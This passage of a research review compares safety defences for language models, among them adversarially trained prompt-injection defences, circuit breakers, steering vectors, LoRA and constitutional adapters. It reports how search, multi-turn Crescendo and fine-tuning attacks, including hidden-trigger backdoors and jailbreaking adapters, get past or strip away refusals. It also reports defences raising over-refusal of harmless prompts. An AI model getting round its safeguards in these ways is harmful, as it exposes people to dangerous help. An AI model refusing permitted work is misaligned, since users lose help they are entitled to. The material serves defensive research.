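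The table compares the two defences under adaptive attacks that neither was trained against. In both the search attack, which Nasr and colleagues used, and tree search, a language model rewrites its earlier attempts. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: no defence | Llama 3.1 8B: Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B: SecPO | Qwen3.6 27B: no defence | Qwen3.6 27B: Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6 27B: SecPO |
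|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 800 tries | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 tries | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, 10 tries | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

SecPO did not reduce Llama's general ability. Across six tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following, Llama averaged 47.5% with SecPO and 46.9% without a defence. The protection also carried over to AgentDojo, although SecPO's training data contained no tasks with tools. On AgentDojo, the search attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against Qwen with SecPO and 78.8% of the time with Meta-SecAlign.

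LoRA can therefore support much more robust behaviour than the earlier results suggested. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that training against stronger attacks reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test, and that the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

The Qwen results also complicate the objection to fixed training sets. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen on injections saved from the Llama run rather than searching for new ones, so Qwen learned from a fixed set of attacks optimised against another model. Training on weak attacks seems to have been more of a problem than training on a fixed set.

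Even weak attacks can be enough with a different training signal. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained only an adapter on Qwen3.6 27B, using simple inserted injections much like those for Meta-SecAlign. During training, the model writes an answer to the injected input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token as if the injection were absent. The feedback for token $z_t$ is

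$$A_t = \log p_0(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Words that serve only the injected instruction are unlikely under the clean input, so they get a negative score even when the rest of the answer is fine. DPO can only prefer one whole answer to another.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against this model, 61.2% against a version that Peng and colleagues trained with a single score for each answer, and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. This was their main adaptive test, so how well the defence would withstand a long search is less clear than it is for SecPO.

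These results are promising, but they come from the defences' own developers, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until other researchers attacked it. The results also concern prompt injection, where the model has a clear marker for text it should not obey, whereas a jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is ACT, whose LoRA adapters limited a trained attacker to success rates between 0% and 33% on five reasoning models. The failures that Nasr and colleagues found seem to result more from how developers trained the defences than from how many weights they changed. But measuring how much the size of the update still matters would require comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning under the newer training methods.

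### Attacks spread over a conversation

Multi-turn attacks expose another gap in training, because circuit breakers and most other jailbreak defences learned from single requests and answers.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The testers used an ordinary chat interface and could not see the model's weights or token probabilities. For each of 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, up to three testers had 30 minutes each to elicit the behaviour. An attack counted as successful only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful.

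The defences included circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, DeRTa (which trains a model to start refusing partway through an answer) and Cygnet (a proprietary model that uses circuit breaking). The table compares the human results with those of six automated single-turn attacks, where a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Automated attacks combined | Human attackers | Average time per human success |
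|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' own tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

Automated tests were a poor guide to how well the defences would withstand human attackers. Cygnet had looked stronger than circuit breakers in those tests, but the human testers broke it more often. Their comments also suggest that some of the protection made the models worse for ordinary users. One tester wrote that all of the models were too safe to be pleasant to use.

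The gap between the two columns does not isolate the effect of using several messages, because human attackers differ from automated attacks in other ways too. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, but Li and colleagues did not test people limited to a single message for comparison. The table also has no results for Llama 3 without a defence, so it does not show how much each defence helped against people.

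Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) did include the original model in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They automated Crescendo, the attack that gradually leads up to a harmful request, and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. One language model played the attacker, with at most ten turns and ten chances to go back and try a different message, and another judged the results.

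The multi-turn Crescendo attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers, a relative reduction of less than a fifth. Zou and colleagues had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks on the same model by about nine-tenths, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The defence's effect on Crescendo also varied widely between goals, with success rates from 7.1% to 94.4%.

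The 54.2% is approximate because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. For their closer analysis, they therefore carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that each produced the harmful answer they were looking for.

They used these five conversations to examine why the defence failed. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's activations on circuit breaker examples from those on harmless examples. It was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final harmful answer in each conversation, varying how many of the earlier messages the model could see.

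The classifier usually labelled fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful when more of the conversation was included. It labelled many more as harmful when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content. A gradual conversation seems to keep the activations closer to those of the harmless examples, which circuit breaker training is designed to leave unchanged.

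The number of messages may matter less than their content. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole earlier conversation into one user message, the classifier's results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the model's own earlier replies made the answer look more harmful in some cases but had little effect in others. Developers might therefore need to train on harmful answers that follow long, innocent-looking contexts, not just on inputs formatted as conversations.

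This explanation is based on only five successful attacks, all of one type. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it might therefore have been responding to some other difference between those examples and a long conversation.

Activation steering may have a similar weakness, since Crescendo still often succeeded against the model that O'Brien and colleagues steered towards refusal.

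### Higher costs for attackers

Some developers do not claim that their defences can stop a determined attacker alone. *SecAlign* (2024) states that its method, which Meta-SecAlign improves on, is not a standalone solution. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues accept that strong adaptive attacks still defeat Meta-SecAlign and recommend combining it with filters, detectors and limits on what an agent can do.

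Nasr and colleagues ran the same search attack on Llama 3.3 70B and on its Meta-SecAlign version, with and without outside defences, so comparing their results can show what Meta-SecAlign adds to such a system. PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The number of tries is the median needed for a first success, excluding cases where the attack failed.

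| Outside defence | Llama 3.3 70B: success rate | Llama 3.3 70B: tries | Meta-SecAlign: success rate | Meta-SecAlign: tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

Meta-SecAlign made attackers work two to six times harder in each of these settings, but it noticeably reduced their eventual success rate only when combined with MELON. Adding PIGuard lowered the success rate more, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the Meta-SecAlign agent completed from 73% to 38%.

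A few dozen extra tries are a minor obstacle for an automated attack. They matter more if the provider notices failed attempts and limits or suspends the account, and Li and colleagues suggest exploring rate limits as a future defence. But the Meta-SecAlign weights are public, so an attacker can avoid these limits by running the search on their own copy of the model and sending an agent built on it only the injection that worked.

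## Prompts, adapters and steering tested side by side

Results from separate papers can't show whether prompts, adapters or steering work best, because the models, attacks and judges differ too much. Even with no defense in place, plainly worded requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded more than twice as often in *CLEAR* as in the circuit breakers paper. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published claims about which system is safer rest on mismatched comparisons like this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that small samples add to the problem. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

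A study that runs several methods on the same model, with the same attacks and judge, avoids most of these problems, although the researchers may still have tuned one method more carefully than another. Few such studies involve attackers, and the larger ones test ordinary written instructions rather than trained soft prompts. The DefensiveTokens experiments, in which a soft prompt resisted optimised prompt injections less well than LoRA or full fine-tuning did, are still the closest thing to a direct test of soft prompts.

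### Rankings without an attacker

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on a harmless task. Each method had to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept ($s_c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($s_i$) and how fluent it was ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

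$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish.

Across 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, written prompts scored 0.894 on average, LoRA scored 0.615, and a difference-of-averages vector, the kind often used for refusal, scored 0.239. Full fine-tuning was too resource-intensive to test widely, but it scored 0.676 on 20 concepts with the smaller model. On all 500 concepts, that model scored 0.639 with LoRA and 0.715 with prompts.

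The difference-of-averages vector was much better at recognising a concept in text than at making the model produce it. It ranked a text containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that adding a fixed vector makes poor use of the information in the activations.

Steering with single features from a sparse autoencoder did even worse, scoring 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute that result. They used labelled examples to choose the features and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, so the low score may be due more to how the features were selected than to the method.

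Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason that prompts steer so well. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their alternative has a gate that sets the amount at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

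Training adjusts the vector $v$ and the gate's parameters, $w$ and $b$, either to make the steered activations match those a prompt produces or to make the model give the answer it would give with the prompt. With this gate, steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Activation steering loses its advantage when side effects are given more weight. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured 11 side effects, including losses in knowledge, maths and fluency and changes in refusals. On the larger model, the gated vectors raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the 11 measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without doing more damage overall.

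Prompts also carried over best to other languages. On the smaller model, they kept their full benefit when the instructions changed from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. LoRA kept 92%, full fine-tuning 68% (on only 13 concepts) and the difference-of-averages vector 46%. But in all these tests the user was cooperative and never tried to talk the model out of following its prompt.

### Suppressing a concept under attack

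Wu, Yu and colleagues added adversarial pressure. They trained three interventions on each of four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters: a steering vector, a rank-4 LoRA, and LoReFT, which edits only the activations of prompt tokens, within a small learned subspace.

All three used the same objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), so training methods could not explain the differences between them. Each training example has an instruction $x$, an ordinary answer $y$ and an answer $y^c$ that includes the concept. With the intervention switched on, training increases

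$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $\beta$ gives extra weight to $y^c$ when the original model considers it unlikely. DPO would also compare these probabilities with the original model's. RePS leaves that comparison out because the original model would rarely write such answers, and staying close to it would weaken the steering.

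A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, swaps the preferred and rejected answers. For the steering vector, it also replaces addition with removal:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; h\cdot v)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+})-\log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$. It trains one vector that can either introduce a concept or suppress it.

The table gives each method's AxBench score for how well it introduced concepts. For the two smaller models, the scores are averages over two sets of concepts. Scores for the two larger models come from fewer concepts and longer answers, so they are comparable only within a column.

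| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

LoRA did best on the smallest model, and prompts did best by a wide margin on the other three. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search for good settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT on the larger models.

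They then tested suppression, using only the steering vector. The score is the same except that $2 - s_c$ replaces $s_c$, so answers that leave the concept out score higher. When users asked for answers containing the concept, prompts that told the model to avoid it scored between 1.26 and 1.45, and the vectors scored between 0.83 and 1.21.

The attack test used 20 simple rules about the content of an answer, like "include a telephone number". The defence had to stop the model from following the rule while the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt (the developer's instructions). For the two smaller models, Wu, Yu and colleagues tried the vector at two layers.

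| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Steering vector, earlier or only layer | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |
| Steering vector, later layer | 0.557 | 0.518 | not tested | not tested |

Prompts worked less well on larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore earlier ones. A steering vector isn't text, so the user can't override it in the same way. But the vector's advantage depended on the layer, and at the later one it did worse than the prompt on both models.

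Moving the prompt after the user's message made it weaker still, with scores of 0.320, 0.171 and 0.135 on the three larger models. But when a many-shot attack filled the 12-billion-parameter model's input with examples of the rule being broken, a prompt after the user's message did about as well as the vector, and a prompt before it did much worse. With the prompt after the message, the model also tended to reveal the prompt's text in its answers.

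Suppressing a concept is only partly like refusing a harmful request. A phone number is easy to recognise and to leave out of an otherwise complete answer. Harmful requests cover many subjects, and the model has to recognise a request's purpose as well as its topic. It should often withhold the whole answer, which this score would penalise as irrelevant. The first attack targets prompts specifically by telling the model to ignore them, so it shows a real weakness of prompts but is a mild test of steering.

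### Training constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja compared how well prompts, LoRA and steering withstand actual jailbreaks. They first trained LoRAs and steering vectors on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but both methods generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then removed harmful requests and jailbreaks from the training data.

The new data came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that tested each principle, and wrote documents showing good conduct in those situations. About 2,000 were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma, and about 16,300 were stories about an AI character. The documents totaled 45 million tokens.

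A second set of documents, about the same size, served as a control. It came from an invented handbook on careful work, written to resemble the constitution in structure and tone but with no ethical content. The conversations in this set were about topics such as gardening and planning trips. Training on it should teach the model the same writing style without the values.

For each set, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a rank-4 LoRA and a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated steering vector, using the standard next-token prediction loss. They trained both on the base version of Qwen3.5 4B, then attached them to the assistant version without further training.

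The last step subtracts the control. If $B_C A_C$ is the LoRA update from the constitution documents and $B_K A_K$ the one from the control documents, the combined update is

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

which is itself a LoRA, of rank 8. Subtracting the parameters of two gated vectors would not work, because each gate responds differently to the input. The software instead computes what each would add to the current activation, $f_C(h)$ and $f_K(h)$, and adds the difference:

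$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(f_C(h) - f_K(h)\big)$$

Lowet and Kurzeja call the resulting difference LoRA and difference vector "constitutional adapters". In both, $\alpha$ is the adjustable strength.

### Short attacks and long conversations

The comparison included the refusal direction and two prompts, one a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and the other a summary of the constitution about 7,700 tokens long. Lowet and Kurzeja tried more elaborate steering methods, including AlphaSteer, but found that they did not consistently improve on the refusal direction. AlphaSteer had done far better in its developers' own tests.

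The harmful requests came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers with the StrongREJECT rules. Four of the attacks were static. Two others made repeated single-message attempts. Best-of-75 sent up to 75 randomly altered versions of a request, and PAIR used another language model to revise the prompt, with up to 15 tries. The two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and ActorAttack, each typically used around 20 messages. ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through related subjects.

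The first row of the table gives the success rate of each attack without a defence. The other rows show how many percentage points each defence reduced that rate by. For the trained methods, these reductions are averaged over three training runs.

| Defence | Four static attacks | Best-of-75 | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 34.9% | 76.1% | 44.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
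| Safety prompt | 21.9 | 60.5 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Constitution prompt | 23.4 | 44.5 | 25.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal direction | 24.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Constitution vector (gated) | 25.9 | 28.1 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 18.6 |
| Constitution LoRA | 31.9 | 49.8 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 18.0 |
| Difference vector (gated) | 23.4 | 47.4 | 30.5 | 15.3 | 44.0 |
| Difference LoRA | 30.9 | 63.1 | 41.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |

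A short safety prompt did surprisingly well against static attacks and random variations. It was much weaker against PAIR, which adapts its attack to the model's answers, and nearly useless in long conversations. The difference LoRA was best or close to best in every column.

Against the two multi-turn attacks, the difference LoRA and the difference vector each gained about 30 points on average, compared with 8 for the refusal direction and 2 to 4 for the prompts. But about two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded, and Crescendo succeeded around 75% of the time against the difference LoRA.

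A separate test gave a similar ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user seeking help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks for up to 15 turns, and Claude Opus 5 rated the model's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more harmful help. The undefended model scored 7.0. The safety prompt lowered this by 0.4 points, the refusal direction by 1.7, the difference LoRA by 4.5 and the difference vector by 5.4. The test used only ten scenarios, so these figures are rough.

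The gated vectors also varied between training runs. One difference vector cut PAIR's success rate by 5.8 points and another by 45.6, though their training runs differed only in the random seed. A developer would need to train several vectors and test each one before relying on it.

### Prompts weaken with distance

Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the written prompts had worked against short attacks because they were close to the harmful request. A system prompt influences a model's output through the attention blocks, and earlier research had found that attention to system prompts fades over long conversations. A LoRA or steering vector acts at every position, so its distance from the request should matter less.

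One test placed up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a static jailbreak. The prompts protected less as the gap grew, and eventually the model resisted the jailbreak less well with a system prompt than without one, given the same amount of padding. The refusal direction, and especially the constitution-trained and difference versions, stayed effective throughout.

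The test used only one of the four static attacks, because padding greatly changed how well the others worked even on the undefended model. It also varied only the distance, whereas a long conversation gives an attacker many chances to adapt. Fading attention could explain part of the prompts' failure against Crescendo, but those conversations were probably much shorter than the longest padding. The effect of a soft prompt at the start of the input might fade in the same way, because it also acts through attention, but Lowet and Kurzeja did not test one.

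### Over-refusal, coding and tool use

The better protection had substantial drawbacks. The table gives absolute results, again averaged over three runs for the two difference versions. On XSTest, a partial refusal counts as half a refusal. BigCodeBench tests programming, and BFCL tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

| Defence | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Coding (BigCodeBench) | Tool use (BFCL) |
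|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Safety prompt | 10.3% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| Constitution prompt | 13.0% | 44.9% | 71.6% |
| Refusal direction | 15.1% | 43.9% | 77.4% |
| Difference vector (gated) | 25.8% | 38.1% | 65.2% |
| Difference LoRA | 24.3% | 25.0% | 64.0% |

Lowet and Kurzeja report that over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points for both difference versions and the refusal direction on XSTest together with a harder set of harmless prompts. On XSTest alone, it rose by about 20 points for the difference versions. The undefended model already refused 76.4% of the harder set, which left little room for an increase there.

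The loss in coding is more serious, because the difference LoRA cut the model's score by almost half. That would rule it out for many products unless the provider applied it only to suspicious conversations. Knowledge and maths scores fell by only 2 to 5 points.

Some of the protection probably came from a general tendency to refuse. The difference LoRA that best resisted multi-turn attacks gained 41 points on them, but its refusal rate on XSTest also rose by 35 points. Another run gained 25 points on the same attacks, and its XSTest refusal rate rose by only 7 points. The refusal direction gained just 8 points while raising XSTest refusals by 10, so the LoRA must have learned something beyond refusing more often.

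Any method can block more attacks by refusing more, so testing several strengths makes this comparison fairer. Lowet and Kurzeja varied $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.25 for the difference versions and from 0.15 to 0.5 for the refusal direction. The difference LoRA offered a better trade-off between multi-turn defence and over-refusal at every strength they tried. The difference vector did so only at strengths of 1 or more, where over-refusal was higher. A provider could keep the strength low by default and raise it for accounts that a monitor flags, which is not possible with a fixed prompt.

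### Why subtracting the control helped

The control documents contained nothing harmful, yet training on them weakened the model's refusals, as harmless training has done in other cases. The success rate of static attacks rose by an average of 22 points with the control vector and 13 with the control LoRA, and PAIR succeeded almost every time with either.

Lowet and Kurzeja checked whether the difference versions worked only because the control had learned the opposite of refusal, so that subtracting it amounted to adding refusal. Their results count against this. The control vector's directions were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, and applying the control versions alone at a strength of $-1$ made the model easier to attack.

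They conclude that both sets of documents shift the model's writing style away from that of its original training text, and that subtraction cancels this shared shift. The second check is good evidence against the simpler explanation. Subtraction improved protection against repeated and multi-turn attacks but slightly reduced it against static attacks. It also reduced the damage to tool use, especially for the gated vectors.

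### Other models and missing comparisons

Lowet and Kurzeja repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with one training run for each method. The general pattern was the same, but the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent. In tests where the model acted as an email agent, the difference vector made Llama produce broken text.

They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how prompts and adapters would compare on larger ones. In the RePS experiments, LoRA did better than prompts on the smallest model but much worse on the largest.

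They also did not test attacks that use the model's gradients to optimise a prompt against the adapter. PAIR and the multi-turn attacks adapted to the model's answers but used a few dozen messages at most, far fewer than the 800 tries in the search Nasr and colleagues used to break other defences. Even if the provider kept the adapter private, an attacker could train a similar one by following the published recipe, then look for jailbreaks that work on both.

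The comparison also leaves out full fine-tuning on the same documents, so it is unclear whether the adapters' protection is limited by their small size or by the documents. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the adapters would add less to a model whose main training already included more material of this kind.

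## How easily users with fine-tuning or weight access remove the safety behaviour

Lowet and Kurzeja's attackers could only send messages, so they had to get around the adapters. Someone who can retrain the model or who holds its weights may be able to remove a safety intervention entirely. The effort this takes depends first on where the developer put the safety behaviour.

### Leaving it out or training it away

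If a safety intervention is a soft prompt, separate adapter or steering vector, anyone who runs the model can leave it out and get the original model back exactly. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) use this property deliberately in *Jailbreak to Protect*. They trained a LoRA that made Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to about 88% of test requests, and they rely on the original refusals coming back when they detach it.

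Users of a provider's service cannot leave out the intervention, because the provider chooses what its software loads. But if a customer fine-tunes the model, the intervention may no longer match it well. Some mismatch seems tolerable, since Lowet and Kurzeja trained their adapters on a base model and the adapters still worked when attached to the assistant version.

The provider also has to decide whether to leave the intervention on during the customer's training. If it is on, harmful examples in the customer's data can teach the model to counteract it. If it is off, the model can't learn to counteract it directly, but training can still weaken the underlying model's refusals.

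A merged adapter or full fine-tuning leaves nothing to detach, so an attacker has to change the model itself.

| Where the safety behaviour is | Customer who fine-tunes through a provider | Someone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, separate adapter or steering step | Cannot remove it, but may make it less effective | Leaves it out |
| Merged adapter | Can train against it | Trains or edits it away, or subtracts the adapter if it is public |
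| Full fine-tuning | Can train against it | Trains or edits it away, or runs the earlier model if it is public |

### What later training does to refusals

A small share of harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusals. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on 19,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers (5% of the data). This raised compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 2.7% to 60.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma 3 4B. Both models also became better at following ordinary instructions, so a customer who tested only that would not have noticed the problem.

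Once the fine-tuning data includes some harmful examples, adding more makes little difference. Ham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, varying how many were harmful and how many were school maths problems. The model gave harmful answers to 75.2% of test requests when 100 of the examples were harmful, and to 81.0% when all 1,000 were.

The effect of harmless data is less certain. In the same experiment, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 33.0% of the time after training on maths alone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.9% for the similar Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same maths dataset, compared with 5.1% before. The two studies used different harmful requests and judges, and the second study shows that both choices can change the conclusion. Its maths-trained model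 looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

They also found that Qwen3 4B had mostly become incoherent, rather than dangerous, after training on multiple-choice science questions. Its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but many of those answers were single letters that the judge, Llama Guard, labelled unsafe. In most of their experiments, harmful answers became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data and then less common. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model was less safe on average than when it started.

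Some attacks remove refusals only when a message contains a trigger, so ordinary safety tests, which don't include the trigger, miss them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced one such attack in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments. The trigger appeared in 20 of the 440 training examples. With the trigger present, a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model complied with 82% of 50 harmful requests, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with 56%. Without it, both models refused every request.

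Retraining on 50 refusals cut the rate of the hidden behaviour to 6% in Qwen. It clearly failed in Llama, where the rate rose from 82% to 88%, a difference of only three answers.

An attacker can also publish an adapter with a hidden trigger and wait for others to merge it into their models. Testing each adapter separately may not be enough, because adapters that are harmless alone could weaken safety when combined.

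### Repairing a customer's adapter

A provider that runs the training can change the training method or correct the resulting model. SaLoRA changes the method by adding a fixed safety module meant to preserve the model's activations on harmful requests. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained models with SaLoRA on their data with 5% harmful examples, Llama still complied with 40.6% of harmful requests. Gemma complied with 54.6%, more than with ordinary LoRA.

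Their own method, CSULoRA, leaves the training alone and edits the finished adapter. It needs the weights of the model before and after its original instruction and safety training, here called alignment. From the difference between the two, it finds the main input and output directions that alignment used in each matrix. Let $P_R$ and $P_L$ be matrices that keep only the parts of an input and an output in those directions, and let $\bar P_R$ and $\bar P_L$ keep the rest. The customer's update then splits into four parts:

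$$\Delta W = P_L\Delta W P_R + P_L\Delta W\bar P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W\bar P_R$$

CSULoRA keeps the first part, which lies in the alignment directions on both sides. It multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_1 + 0.05\,(E_1+E_2+E_3+E_4)$$

where $E_b$ is the squared size of part $b$. Suppose that the four squared sizes are 1, 1, 1 and 7. $E_{\text{ref}}$ is then 1.5, so the second and third parts shrink to 60% of their original size and the fourth to about 18%. The largest departures from the alignment directions shrink most, but nothing disappears completely. A last step compresses the result into a LoRA of the original rank.

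With this correction, Llama complied with 1.7% of harmful requests and Gemma with 1.3%, both slightly below the rates before the customer's training. That training had raised Llama's instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, and the correction lowered it to 79.2%. Gemma lost none of what it had learned from the training.

These numbers are impressive for a method that uses no harmful examples, but the reasoning behind it has a gap. The method doesn't distinguish between opposite ways of moving along the alignment directions, so an update that exactly reversed the alignment would lie almost entirely within them and pass through nearly unchanged. A customer who can only upload data doesn't choose the update directly, and in these experiments the harmful part evidently lay mostly outside those directions. That won't necessarily hold in other cases, particularly as Ponkshe and colleagues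 found that the main directions of safety training also serve other purposes.

The test was also easy to pass. It used plainly worded requests and counted any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe, even if it went on to help.

SafeLoRA, an older method, projects parts of the customer's update fully onto alignment directions instead of shrinking the remainder. In the same test it brought Gemma down to 4.0% but left Llama at 62.1%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it could greatly reduce accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B trained for maths, its safest version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but the maths score fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Other settings kept the score at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. On one Qwen model trained for science, every version they selected was both less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA. A provider with many customers would have to check safety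 and accuracy for each model and task.

### Buffering during training

Ham and colleagues prevent some of the damage by making the model temporarily unsafe. The provider attaches its jailbreaking LoRA, keeps it frozen, and trains the customer's LoRA alongside it. Because the model already gives harmful answers, the customer's LoRA learns little from harmful examples.

The arithmetic of the loss shows why. If the model gives the next token in an example probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and it changes with that token's raw score at a rate of

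$$p - 1$$

When a model that normally refuses gives a harmful token a probability of 0.2, the rate is $-0.8$, so training strongly raises that probability. The rate is only $-0.05$ once the jailbreaking LoRA has raised the probability to 0.95, so training has much less effect. The model keeps learning from the maths problems because they are still unfamiliar.

The provider then detaches the jailbreaking LoRA and adds another, trained earlier to restore refusals in the jailbroken model. Simply adding it would interfere with what the customer's LoRA has learned. The method therefore weakens the part of the refusal update $\Delta W_R$ that shares output directions with the customer's update $\Delta W_U$, and averages the two:

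$$W' = W + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Delta W_U + (I-\alpha QQ^{\top})\,\Delta W_R\Big)$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the output directions of the customer's LoRA, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the overlap to remove.

When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 75.2% to 8.1% and its maths score rose from 69.0% to 76.6%. When all of the data was harmful, the rate of harmful answers fell from 81.0% to 8.8%.

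The buffer accounts for only part of the method's safety. The harmful answer rate was 18.0% with buffering alone and 9.6% with the refusal LoRA alone. However, the refusal LoRA alone gave a maths score of only 67.3%, compared with 77.5% for the complete method, so the buffer's main contribution may be to let the provider add refusals without badly hurting performance on the customer's task.

The customer's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the provider's, which makes the test more realistic. The buffer has to be strong. When Ham and colleagues trained both of the provider's LoRAs on 100 examples instead of 5,000, 20.8% of the final model's answers were harmful. They warn that the method may become less reliable as models become harder to jailbreak.

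Li, Liu and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks on another. A provider therefore can't assume that buffering or a later repair will also stop hidden triggers.

### Strengthening a model before release

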